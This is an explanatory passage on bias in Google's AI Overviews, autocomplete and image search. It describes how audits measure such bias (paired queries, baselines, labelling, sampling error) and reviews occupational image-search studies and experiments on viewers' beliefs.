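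Saliou, a journalist at the French technology site Next, tried the prompts on the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three gave more favourable answers about the Western nationalities tested than about several African ones. All three also presented "gitans", a French word for Roma, as dangerous, which Saliou attributes to a widespread but little recognised prejudice. Only Gemini responded directly to the bare statement. ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only after a direct question, which may have changed what the test measured, so the results don't support ranking the three companies.

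Chatbots can answer without ranked web results, so the comparison points towards associations the models learned in training. The evidence is indirect because the Gemini chatbot is not the customised model behind AI Overviews.

Two observations about AI Overviews fit this explanation. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, describes a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply that treated the phrase as flirting. The system evidently answered some first-person statements as a chatbot would, instead of summarising pages about the phrase. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, found in October that AI Overviews often appear even when Google can't match the query to specific pages. According to Google's 2024 post *AI Overviews*, the feature does not simply generate text from training data as a chatbot might.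 But there can have been few pages about being alone with a Somali before August 2026, so the model probably supplied most of the answer itself.

### Wanting a white or a black doctor

Three weeks before the Futurism report, Google had given a different explanation for a similar complaint. Users found that AI Overviews answered "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?" differently. Katie Miller, a podcaster who had worked in the first Trump administration, called the response "peak woke". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026), Google said that the answer seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search". It also said that this did not happen for all queries, that Gemini itself did not respond that way, and that it would improve the result.

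If Google's description of the doctor case is right, then, as in the national IQ case, the chatbot did not share the AI Overview's problem. This suggests that the problem came from the retrieved pages. In the "alone" case, by contrast, Next found a similar slant in chatbots. The comparison is rough because Google reported the Gemini result in its own defence.

Different answers about the two doctors aren't necessarily biased either, because the web contains different material on the two questions. Pages about patients who want a white doctor often discuss racist refusals of treatment, while pages about patients who want a Black doctor often discuss evidence on health and mistrust of medicine. For example, Marcella Alsan and colleagues randomly assigned Black men in Oakland to doctors and found that those who saw a Black doctor chose more preventive care (*Does Diversity Matter for Health?*,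 2019). A good summary could include that evidence and still apply the same moral standard to both patients. In the "alone" queries, by contrast, nothing about being Algerian justified giving an emergency number.

### Earlier cases

Such complaints long predate AI Overviews. Around 2011, Safiya Noble, who studies information and race, searched Google for "black girls" and found a pornographic site at the top of the results. Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) records that by August 2012 Google had changed its ranking and pornography no longer led the results for Black girls, though searches for Latina and Asian girls still returned sexualised pages. In 2020 the news site The Markup entered "Black girls" in Google's tool for suggesting advertising keywords, and most of the suggestions were pornographic, while "White girls" returned no suggestions. Google then blocked suggestions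 for the other groups as well.

In 2013 UN Women ran advertisements that placed real Google autocomplete suggestions over women's mouths. Google had completed "women shouldn't" with "have rights", and "women need to" with "be put in their place". Google generally explained that autocomplete suggestions reflect what other people search for. In December 2016 it removed the suggestion "evil" for "are women" and "are jews" after the Observer reported that it could appear for both.

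In June 2015, Google Photos, which labels users' pictures automatically, labelled a picture of the Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped using the label. In January 2018, WIRED uploaded tens of thousands of animal pictures to the app and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. The New York Times found that gorillas were still missing from search results in May 2023. Blocking the label prevents the app from repeating the insult, but doesn't show whether the current model would still make the mistake.

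Kabir Alli, a teenager from Virginia, posted a video in June 2016 of two Google image searches. "Three black teenagers" returned many police mugshots, and "three white teenagers" returned stock photos of smiling groups. Google said its image results reflect how often types of pictures appear online and how people describe them, not the company's views. Pictures from the news coverage soon appeared in the results.

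In October 2018, Chris Hoffman of the technology site How-To Geek reported that Microsoft's Bing was offering antisemitic, racist and anti-Muslim search suggestions, including in image search. Microsoft said it took the matter seriously and removed offensive suggestions once it learned of them. It had already restricted the completions for "Jews are", but that restriction did not cover the new phrases.

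Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, on his own time in December 2023. The prompt "car accident" sometimes gave him pictures of women in underwear beside wrecked cars. Jones reported this internally and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. After CNBC published his account, Microsoft blocked several other prompts he had complained about, including "pro choice", but CNBC found that "car accident" still produced disturbing pictures.

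Google's experimental AI search, the forerunner of AI Overviews, produced a milder example in 2023. Gizmodo searched for "greatest rock stars", "best CEOs" and "best chefs" and got lists of only men.

### What probably caused each one

The autocomplete suggestions in the UN Women and Bing examples almost certainly came from what users had typed, but people who begin a query with "women shouldn't" or "Jews are" are probably not typical of the public.

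Noble's results probably came from web pages and the businesses behind them. Pornographic sites had a commercial reason to compete for the phrase "black girls", and few other sites as skilled at search ranking competed for it. The difference between the two sets of teenagers most likely came from labels. Stock agencies describe the people in a picture to sell it, and news sites describe suspects by race, so the same three words can match an advertisement or a crime report. Clicks may have strengthened the difference, as they may have for "CEO".

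The Google Photos error must have come from the image model, because Alciné had not typed a label or a query. Former Google employees told the New York Times that the training pictures included too few Black people. Jones's pictures also came from an image model, but it is unclear from them whether the cause was the captions the model learned from or a step that rewrote the prompt. Rules that a company adds can also cause offence. According to GZERO Media, when Gemini drew Nazi soldiers as Black and Asian people in 2024, Google blamed its own tuning to show a range of people.

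A screenshot of an AI search answer usually shows only the text and a few links, not the extra queries the system ran, the pages it fetched or any safety flag. The false answer about Obama, however, cited a source that people could check. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell followed the citation and found that the system had misread a chapter in a scholarly book, which discussed the rumour that Obama was Muslim without endorsing it.

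## How bias is measured, and where the measures can mislead

The journalists who tested "I'm alone with a" showed that Google's warnings depended on the group named, but none published a count. An audit produces counts by running fixed queries many times, then compares the totals for different groups. The choice of queries, comparison, labels or sample size can hide a bias or create the appearance of one.

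### Paired queries and the arrest adverts

Paired queries are identical except for the group named, so a difference in the results must come from that word or from chance. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had earlier used the same design to study hiring. They sent employers near-identical résumés under names typical of white or Black Americans, and those with white names got 50% more calls for interviews.

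Latanya Sweeney of Harvard examined search adverts in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). When she searched for her own name, an advert appeared with the headline "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" It came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records but had no arrest record for her.

Sweeney took 63 first names that parents had given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white ones, and looked online for real people with those names. She found 2,184 full names, 835 with a Black-identifying first name and 1,349 with a white-identifying one. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google adverts, clearing the browser's cookies every time.

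Instant Checkmate's adverts came up 1,126 times on Reuters. The word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 adverts for black-identifying names (60%) and in 308 of the 638 for white-identifying names (48%). The gap is about 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 17, so chance is a poor explanation. The paper gives the total number of arrest adverts as 544, although 291 and 308 make 599. Exactly 55 adverts used the wording "Background Check, Arrest Records", so Sweeney probably left those out of the total. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups.

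The size of the difference depends on whether one counts per advert or per name searched. Among the Reuters adverts, those for black-identifying names were 1.24 times as likely to mention arrest. Per name searched, such adverts appeared for 35% of black-identifying names and 23% of white-identifying names, a ratio of 1.5. The two measures differ much more on google.com, where 92% of Instant Checkmate's adverts for black-identifying names and 80% of those for white-identifying names suggested an arrest. Few white-identifying names brought up the company's adverts there, so the shares per name searched were 40% and 4%. Sweeney's tests compare only the adverts that appeared, which isolates the wording. The figures per search also reflect which names the company chose to bid on, and that choice may have depended on things other than race.

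The study could not determine what caused the difference. Instant Checkmate could have supplied harsher wording for black-identifying names, but its founders told Sweeney that they gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. Google's system could also have produced the pattern. An advertiser may submit several texts for one search, and the system shows them equally often at first, then favours whichever gets the most clicks. If people clicked "Arrested?" a little more often beside black-identifying names, the system would show it there more often, even if nobody at either company intended that. Sweeney would have needed the texts that the advertiser submitted and Google's record of clicks to tell these explanations apart.

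The surnames also differed between the two groups because they came from real people, so a difference due to surnames could be mistaken for one due to first names. Comparing Latanya Smith with Kristen Smith would have avoided this, but the adverts appeared only for exact full names that the company had bid on.

### What to compare the results with

A query such as "CEO" names no group, so the auditor has to decide what share of women, or of Black people, would count as unbiased. Suppose women make up 39% of the people in an occupation but 20% of the people in the search results. That is 30 percentage points below an equal split and 19 points below their share of the workforce. If the results showed 45% women, they would be 5 points below an equal split but 6 points above the workforce share, so two auditors using these different benchmarks would disagree about which sex the system favoured.

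People who favour equal shares argue that "engineer" is the name of a job, so a picture of a woman answers the query as well as a picture of a man. They add that today's workforce reflects past discrimination, and that children learn from search results which copy it that the job belongs to one sex. The standard is simple for men and women, but for race it depends on how many groups the auditor recognises. Each group would get 25% of the images with four categories and about 14% with seven, regardless of its share of the population.

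People who favour comparing image search results with national labour statistics see search as a source of information and want its pictures to be accurate. They argue that a page on which half the firefighters are women would misinform anyone who wanted to know who does the job now. The data are also public. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, publishes the shares of women and of several racial groups in hundreds of occupations every year. But American figures are an odd standard for a user in Kenya, and search terms don't always match the job titles in the statistics. "Doctor" can mean a surgeon, a family doctor or someone with a PhD.

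Others prefer the world's population as the target, because the large image generators serve users in most countries and a prompt such as "a person" doesn't specify a country. For sex, this is almost the same as equal shares of men and women. For ethnicity, it makes a large difference, since about 35% of the world's people live in India and China. A user in Norway or Nigeria might then get pictures of "a person" that don't look like the people around them.

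Under the no-difference standard, paired queries that differ only in the group they name should get the same answer. This avoids having to decide whether results should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Supporters of the standard say that if a query about being alone with someone warrants an emergency number, the system should give it as readily when that person is Italian as when they are Algerian. The standard is easiest to defend when the group has no bearing on the answer. It works less well for questions such as those about wanting a white or a Black doctor, where a good answer might draw on different evidence for each. It also fails to detect insults that a system directs equally at every group.

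The choice between these baselines is partly moral, so more data won't settle it. An auditor can at least publish the raw share, which lets readers apply their own baseline. Auditors should also report the baseline alongside any gap in percentage points. A 19-point shortfall leaves out about half the women in an occupation that is 39% female, but only about a fifth in one that is 90% female.

### Labelling the people in a picture

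Auditors have to label the people in the pictures before they can calculate any group's share. Most use several human coders and accept the majority's answer. Raw agreement between coders can overstate their reliability when one label is common. If two coders agree on 90% of the pictures and each labels 80% of them as men and the rest as women, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

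When researchers have no picture of a person, they can use the person's name to infer race, with some error. Sweeney found usable photographs for 1,428 of her 2,184 names. About 88% of the people with black-identifying first names looked Black to her, and 96% of those with white-identifying names looked white. The rate was much lower for some names, such as Jamal (48%) and Leroy (50%). The photographs were her only check, so these rates measure how well names predict appearance.

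Face classifiers, programs that label faces automatically, can process thousands of images, but their error rates may differ by group. In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The highest error rate among the three classifiers was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

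Errors that uneven can create a bias in the audit itself. Let p be the true share of women, a the share of women whom the classifier labels as men, and b the share of men whom it labels as women. The audit will report

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose 39% of the people pictured are women, exactly matching the workforce. If the classifier mislabels 34.7% of the women as men and 0.8% of the men as women, the audit reports 26% women, a false shortfall of 13 points. This case is extreme because it assumes that all the women are darker-skinned and all the men lighter-skinned. Classifiers have also improved. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to about 17%. The remedy is to have people check a sample of each group, because a single overall accuracy figure can hide a high error rate in one of them.

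Many auditors record skin tone instead of race. One scale they use comes from the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick, who devised it in 1975 to estimate how easily a patient's skin burns in ultraviolet light. Its first version had four types, all for white skin, and dermatologists later added two for brown and black skin. In 2022, Google released a scale designed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, which has ten shades and more detail at the dark end.

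Both scales still require judgement. In 2022, Matthew Groh and colleagues compared Fitzpatrick ratings of 460 images of skin conditions. Three dermatologists agreed with crowdworkers about as well as they agreed with each other, while software that estimated skin type from pixel colours matched the dermatologists less well. In 2023, Candice Schumann and colleagues at Google reported that trained annotators using the Monk scale could match an expert's ratings even in poor lighting, but that annotators in different parts of the world used the categories in systematically different ways.

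Skin tone is also different from race. Many people in southern India have darker skin than many Black Americans, and siblings can differ by several shades. Lighting and make-up also change how dark someone's skin looks in a picture. A finding that results favour lighter skin therefore can't be compared directly with labour statistics, which record self-reported race. The American statistics also count Hispanic origin separately, so a person can be both white and Hispanic, while someone coding a photograph usually has to pick one.

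A person's apparent gender can also differ from their gender identity. In 2019 Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues at the University of Colorado tested how four commercial services classified gender in 2,450 Instagram portraits of people who had tagged their own gender. The services were right for about 98% of women and men who weren't tagged as transgender. They mislabelled trans men as women up to 38% of the time, and they were wrong about every person tagged as nonbinary, agender or genderqueer because they could only label people male or female. Generated images don't show real people who could be asked their gender, so an audit of an image generator can only measure how the people in its images look to viewers.

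### Sampling error and repeated runs

Suppose an auditor generates 50 pictures of a CEO and 40 show men. The share is 80%, but another 50 pictures would probably give a different number. A common formula for the likely range, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n the number of pictures and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The result rules out equal shares, but it fits an occupation that is 70% male as well as one that is 88% male. It would take nearly 700 pictures to bring the margin down to about 3 points each way.

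Very small samples can produce impressive percentages. Sweeney mentions in the abstract that Dustin, a white-identifying name, drew an arrest advert 81% of the time on one site and 100% on the other. The 81% is based on 47 adverts and the 100% on one.

The interval also assumes independent draws, which is reasonable for an image generator given the same prompt repeatedly. For image search, the auditor can count the men in the top 50 pictures, so their share is exact apart from labelling errors. The result becomes uncertain when the auditor generalises to other queries, and then the number of queries matters more than the number of pictures. An audit that collects 50 pictures for each of 20 occupations has 1,000 pictures but a sample of only 20 occupations. An auditor who tests many groups will also find some differences by chance. If 100 comparisons involve no real difference, about five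 will still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Audit results vary with location, language and date, and no formula for sampling error covers that variation. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, the full report on the child-safety tests of July 2026, acknowledges this. The testers ran 2,624 interactions between 19 May and 1 July, all from accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some answers named nearby hospitals or local treatment programmes. Google told them that it had changed some of the answers before the report came out, so nobody can now repeat those tests on the same product. The "alone" answers in English, French and Russian seem to have improved at different times, so an audit in English is weak evidence about the other languages.

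Adverts varied from one search to the next long before AI answers appeared. Sweeney's list contained 62 names twice. On Reuters, 37 of these drew different adverts the second time, 7 drew the same one and 18 drew none. The best protection against this variation is to run both searches in a pair within minutes of each other, from the same place, and to repeat the pair many times, so that any local or temporary effect applies to both groups alike.

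### Queries that nobody types

Companies often respond to an audit by calling its queries unrealistic. In July 2026, Google dismissed Common Sense Media's queries as contrived and said they "don't reflect how people use Search". Google also said it could not replicate or verify many of the responses (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*).

Google's failure to reproduce a response is poor evidence that it never appeared, because answers to the testers' history questions often changed from one run to the next. This variation also makes any audit that runs each query only once less reliable, so the testers often ran a prompt several times.

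Google has a better point about realism, at least for some of the tests. Common Sense Media wrote many prompts to imitate how children search, but it took or adapted 600 from standard benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for AI systems. One benchmark, the Bias Benchmark for QA, describes an ambiguous situation involving two people and asks which of them did something. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Few children would type such a question into Google. AI Overviews scored 2.02 out of 5 on these questions and AI Mode scored 1.45, because both usually chose the person who fitted the stereotype. Their averages over all 600 prompts were 3.95 and 4.04, so a reader who saw only the averages would miss the problem and rank the two products in the opposite order.

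Such questions can show that a system relies on a stereotype when it lacks information, but not how many people see the result. Estimating that requires the sum of n(q) × b(q) over all queries q, where n(q) is how often people type the query and b(q) is the chance of a biased answer. A query that ten people type each day, with a 90% chance of a biased answer, produces about nine biased answers a day, while one that a million people type, with a 0.1% chance, produces about a thousand. An outside auditor can estimate b(q) by running the query repeatedly, but only the company that runs the system has the logs that give n(q) for all users. Google Trends, a public tool, shows relative interest instead of counts and provides little information about rare queries.

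Google's statement gave no figures on what children search for. Without them, the objection justifies doubting estimates of how common a harm is, but not dismissing the harm. Google could show how common it is by running the auditors' tests on a random sample of real queries and publishing the results.

Outsiders also have trouble testing the live product. Google removed many of Common Sense Media's test accounts during the group's work. Google offers independent evaluators a test environment, but it may behave differently from the public version. Common Sense Media wants protected accounts for safety researchers. Sweeney, in her acknowledgements, thanks two Harvard lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

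### What European law has given researchers

The European Union's Digital Services Act was supposed to reduce this dependence on the companies. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, published by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large companies, describes both. Researchers can ask a company directly for public data, but a national regulator must vet them before they can get internal data, which could include query logs. To pass, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU, a category that includes discrimination. Newsrooms such as Futurism would probably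 not qualify as research organisations.

The route to internal data opened in October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes one team's application for TikTok data, submitted on the first day. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it fell short on five of seven points, including proof of independence and data security. Two of the team had taken part in a pilot that discussed the procedure at length, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the rejection.

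By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). A Commission official confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). By mid-September regulators had still not approved a single request for internal data, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German institute GESIS (summarised in Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*). Weller added that researchers have to guess what data a search engine holds before requesting it, because the catalogues that companies must publish are superficial. The Digital Services Act covers Google, Bing and, since a recent decision, ChatGPT as search engines.

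Researchers have obtained more through the route to public data, but slowly. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* lists inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data among the obstacles in the route's first year. The Commission has fined X for failing to comply. Public data are of limited use for studying bias in search, because auditors can already see the results but don't have users' queries.

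Google's competitors may get those queries sooner. Under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission ordered Google to share search records with rival engines and AI chatbots. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that the company tried and failed to remove most of the unique queries from the data. Data voids occur in rare queries, so an auditor of bias would want them too. But the law gives this right to companies that run search services, and a university group would probably not qualify. Licensing should begin in January 2027, though Google has appealed, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

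## Image search: audits, and experiments on viewers

Image search is easier to audit than AI answers because a researcher can download the first 100 pictures for a job title and compare them with labour statistics. Several teams have also run experiments on whether such pictures change viewers' beliefs.

### The first occupational audits

Most later work builds on *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), by Kay, Matuszek and Munson. In July 2013 the researchers downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of 96 occupations, and online workers labelled the people in every picture. The researchers then dropped the occupations that were hard to label. For example, many of the firefighters were silhouettes, hairdressers usually appeared with clients, and a search for "baker" returned people with that surname. For the remaining 45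 occupations, they compared the share of women in the images with the share in US labour statistics.

In an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, their model predicted that about 45% of the pictures would show women (95% interval: 39% to 48%). The results also seemed to exaggerate each job's existing imbalance, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.06). Both tendencies reduce the share of women pictured in jobs that men dominate, but they roughly cancel out in jobs that women dominate. The gap was much larger than average for chief executives, with women making up 11% of those pictured and 27% of actual US chief executives (Langston, 2015). Those searches date from the same July (University of Washington, 2015).

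Kay and colleagues also asked online workers to rate the pictures on adjectives such as "professional" and "inappropriate". Pictures of the sex that was more common in a job got better ratings. The researchers called one version of this the "sexy construction worker problem", because most of the female construction workers in the results were sexualised caricatures. The raters' prejudices may explain some of the difference, but the researchers could not separate their effect from that of the pictures' quality.

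In the next experiment, participants saw eight pictures for an occupation, with a mix of women and men set by the researchers, and picked one for an imaginary business presentation. They tended to pick the sex that was more common in the job, even after the researchers controlled for how professional or attractive each picture looked. They also rated a page of results higher when it fitted the stereotype. If people click on image results in the same way, their clicks could push stereotypical pictures up the ranking, as Golebiewski and boyd suggested for "CEO".

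In the last experiment, participants estimated the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later, they saw a manipulated page of results and immediately estimated again. The page accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, and the participant's first estimate mattered far more. Later papers often cite this as a 7% shift in people's beliefs, which overstates the effect. If 7% is the weight of the page in the regression, as the description suggests, a page with 75% women instead of 25% would raise a viewer's estimate by only 3.5 percentage points (0.07 × 50). The first estimates were also fairly accurate, since the real shares explained about 72% of the variation in them.

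Pew Research Center's *Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (2018) extended the comparison to 105 occupations and found that men were overrepresented in the results for most of them. But the results were less segregated than the labour market. According to HR Dive, one sex held at least 80% of the jobs in 38% of the occupations, while only 21% of the image searches were that lopsided. This is hard to reconcile with the exaggeration that Kay and colleagues reported.

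Labelling may explain part of the disagreement. Pew Research Center used software to estimate the sex of the people in over 10,000 images, and random errors pull extreme shares towards the middle. If the software mislabelled 10% of each sex, a page with 85% men would appear to have 78% (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1), just under the 80% line. Machine labels can also overstate the shortage of women. Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems*, found that commercial software recognised women in pictures at substantially lower rates than men.

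In *An Image of Society*, Metaxa, Gan and colleagues (2021) audited race as well as gender. For an occupation with 50% women, they found 42% women in the image results. For an occupation with 22% people of colour, the share in the US workforce as a whole, they found 16%. The gap for women is larger in percentage points (8 against 6), but the gap for people of colour is larger relative to their share of the occupation (about 27% against 16%). The researchers saw little improvement since the first audit. Their 42% is within that audit's interval of 39% to 48%, so the two studies don't show that the representation of women got worse either.

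In a second study, Metaxa and colleagues showed participants search results with different proportions of women and people of colour. Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) recount in *Perceptions in Pixels* that these proportions affected how interested people were in an occupation, how inclusive they thought it was and whether they expected to feel valued there. The responses also depended on the viewer's own race and sex. Results can have this effect even on people whose beliefs about an occupation are accurate, since a woman may know how many engineers are women and still conclude from a page of men that she would not fit in.

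### Searches for a "person"

About half of all people are women, which gives a baseline for judging image searches for "person". Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, compared the results across countries. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis translated "person" into each country's main language, searched Google through a local internet address, and counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. The first round, in August 2021, covered 37 countries, and the second, three months later, 52. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

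The share of men was higher in countries that scored worse on the World Economic Forum's index of gender equality, which combines work, education, health and political power. The correlation was 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second, so inequality accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries. This doesn't show that inequality caused the difference, because unequal countries also tend to differ from equal ones in language, wealth and what people publish online. A single search word is also a noisy measure, and the results for the 30 countries in both rounds correlated at only 0.60.

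Vlasceanu and Amodio then showed 130 Americans pages of pictures for four unfamiliar trades: chandler (a candle maker), draper (a cloth seller), peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The pictures came from Google, but the researchers made some pages 90% men and others 50%. After each page, participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job. They named a woman 58% of the time after a balanced page and 31% after a male-dominated one. When they later had to hire one of two applicants from photographs, they chose the woman about 64% of the time after balanced pages and about 39% after male-dominated ones, going by the paper's test statistics.

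That is a large difference for one look at a page of pictures, but the conditions favoured it. Participants knew almost nothing else about the trades, and no one's job depended on the choice. They had also answered the same question about men and women just before seeing the pictures, so some may have guessed what the researchers were studying. The balanced pages support this suspicion, because participants who copied the proportions would have hired women half the time. Whatever its cause, the effect also occurred in the other direction in two further experiments, with 137 and 128 participants, which used pages with 70% women. Participants came to expect women in those trades, and in the second experiment they also hired more women.

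The 90% pages were also probably unlike what an American searching for "person" would have seen at the time. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) used 240 automated browsers to search in English from London, Ohio and California in March 2021. They searched Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. On Google, women made up about half of the people in the results for "person", but only about 30% for "intelligent person". The researchers conclude that Google had corrected the plain query without dealing with the underlying associations, an explanation that fits the numbers but remains a guess.

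The other engines gave very different results. Ulloa and colleagues say Bing was four times as likely to show a man as a woman for "person", but they seem to have misread their odds ratio of 0.228. That ratio is the odds of a woman divided by the odds of a man. Because each picture in their sample shows either a man or a woman, the odds of a man are the inverse of the odds of a woman, so the ratio equals the odds of a woman squared. Those odds are therefore √0.228 ≈ 0.48, or about 32% women. Google's figures for "intelligent person" confirm this reading, since its ratio of 0.188 gives the 30% that the researchers report. By the same calculation, women made up about 17% of the results on Yandex and 68% on Baidu. Most people search Yandex in Russian and Baidu in Chinese, so these English searches are weak evidence of what those users normally see.

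Ulloa and colleagues also measured face prominence, the height of the head divided by the visible height of the body. Earlier studies had found that people seem more intelligent and assertive when their faces are more prominent, and that media tend to show men this way. On Google, men's faces were more prominent than women's in results for "person" and much more so for "intelligent person", but there was no clear difference between "intelligent man" and "intelligent woman". On Yandex, women's faces were more prominent for "person". Across all engines and measures, 13 of 24 comparisons disadvantaged women, 4 disadvantaged men and 7 showed no significant difference.

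### Pictures compared with text

The earlier audits had covered at most about a hundred occupations, or a handful of words. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) used all 3,495 words for kinds of people in WordNet, a database of English, from "doctor" to "neighbour". They collected the top 100 Google images for each word in August 2020, and 6,392 online workers labelled the faces. The researchers scored each word from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), with 0 meaning equal numbers.

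For the comparison with text, they used word embeddings trained on more than 100 billion words of news articles. They measured whether each word lay closer to terms such as "she" and "woman" or to terms such as "he" and "man". The words' gender associations in the pictures and the text were correlated (r = 0.5), but they were stronger in the pictures. The average position was 0.14 in the pictures and 0.03 in the text. On the picture scale, 0.14 means that 57% of the faces were men's.

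The comparison is difficult because the text has no natural equivalent of "57% men". Its most male word, "guy", originally scored only 0.33, and its most female word, "chairwoman", scored −0.42. The researchers stretched the text scale so that it also ran from −1 to 1, and how biased the text appears depends partly on that choice. They report that other ways of adjusting the scale gave the same result.

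Across 685 occupations, the average was 0.15 in the pictures and 0.08 in labour statistics, which means women made up 42.5% of the people pictured and 46% of the workforce, a gap of only 3.5 points. The researchers also asked 2,500 people which sex they associated with each word. The pictures were closer to these answers than the news text was. They were 0.025 more male than the answers, while the text was 0.084 less male.

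The accompanying experiment, in March 2022, was better designed than most in this field. Guilbeault and colleagues published their plan in advance, and the results replicated those of an earlier version. They randomly divided a sample representative of the US by age, sex and ethnicity into three groups, and 423 people completed the tasks. One group used Google Images to find and upload a picture for each of 22 occupations, another used Google News to find a written description, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples. After each upload, participants rated how strongly they associated an occupation with women or men.

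Participants who searched for images gave ratings that were 0.06 stronger than those of either other group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The text and control groups barely differed. For the occupation "model", the average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group, but few occupations can have shifted that much if the average shift was 0.06. The most likely reason for the shift is that a sentence about a doctor need not mention the doctor's sex, while a photograph nearly always shows it. Guilbeault and colleagues think pictures also have a stronger effect than text when both indicate a person's sex. Their evidence for this is weaker, because participants chose what to upload and those with stronger stereotypes may have chosen differently.

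After the searches, participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. Sorting faster when "man" and "science" share a key than when "woman" and "science" do counts as associating science with men. The image group showed more of this bias than the control group, but not significantly more than the text group (p = 0.09). Three days later, only the image group still differed significantly from the control group. Psychologists dispute how reliable the test is, and the researchers call these results suggestive.

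### Younger women and older men

Women can also appear in the right numbers but look younger than the women who do the job. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women looked younger than men on every platform. Some of the datasets contained celebrities' true ages. In these, female celebrities were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones in pictures from IMDb, 5.4 years younger in those from Google and 3.3 years younger in those from Wikipedia, so the age gap was not only a result of how people judge faces.

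The US Census shows no such general gap among workers. It doesn't publish age and sex together for single occupations, so the researchers compared broad industries. In production and service work, for example, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. Each industry contains many occupations, so this comparison can't show how inaccurate the pictures are for any one of them.

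The age gap tended to be larger in occupations with higher status and pay, but the pattern was very weak. The gap's correlations with status and earnings were between 0.08 and 0.11, so each factor explains about 1% of the variation in the gap across occupations. The paper's abstract overstates this pattern by describing the gap as starkest in those occupations.

The viewer experiment had 459 participants and resembled the one from 2024. One group found and uploaded a picture for each of 22 occupations and then estimated the average age of people in that job. The control group made the same estimates after searching for unrelated things. People who had uploaded a picture of a woman estimated ages 5.5 years lower than those who had uploaded one of a man for the same occupation. This difference partly reflects ideas the participants already held, because they chose the pictures themselves. Compared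 with the control group, those who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded one of a man estimated 0.64 years higher. These two differences add up to 2.4 years, not 5.5, and the paper's main text doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A more careful analysis accounted for the control group's beliefs. Control participants who thought an occupation was mostly female already estimated its workers to be 2.15 years younger. Searching for pictures widened that gap by 0.84 years. This is the best estimate of the pictures' effect, and much smaller than the headline figure.

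The researchers' main evidence doesn't support their further conclusion that image search affects hiring preferences. Control participants recommended hiring older people for occupations they associated with men (r = 0.58). These participants had searched for things like apples and guitars, so the correlation shows a stereotype they already held, not an effect of searching for pictures of workers.

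Finally, in 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, using the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, varying only the applicant's name and the job. On average, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The researchers then had ChatGPT score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, but the advantage of age was greater for men, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

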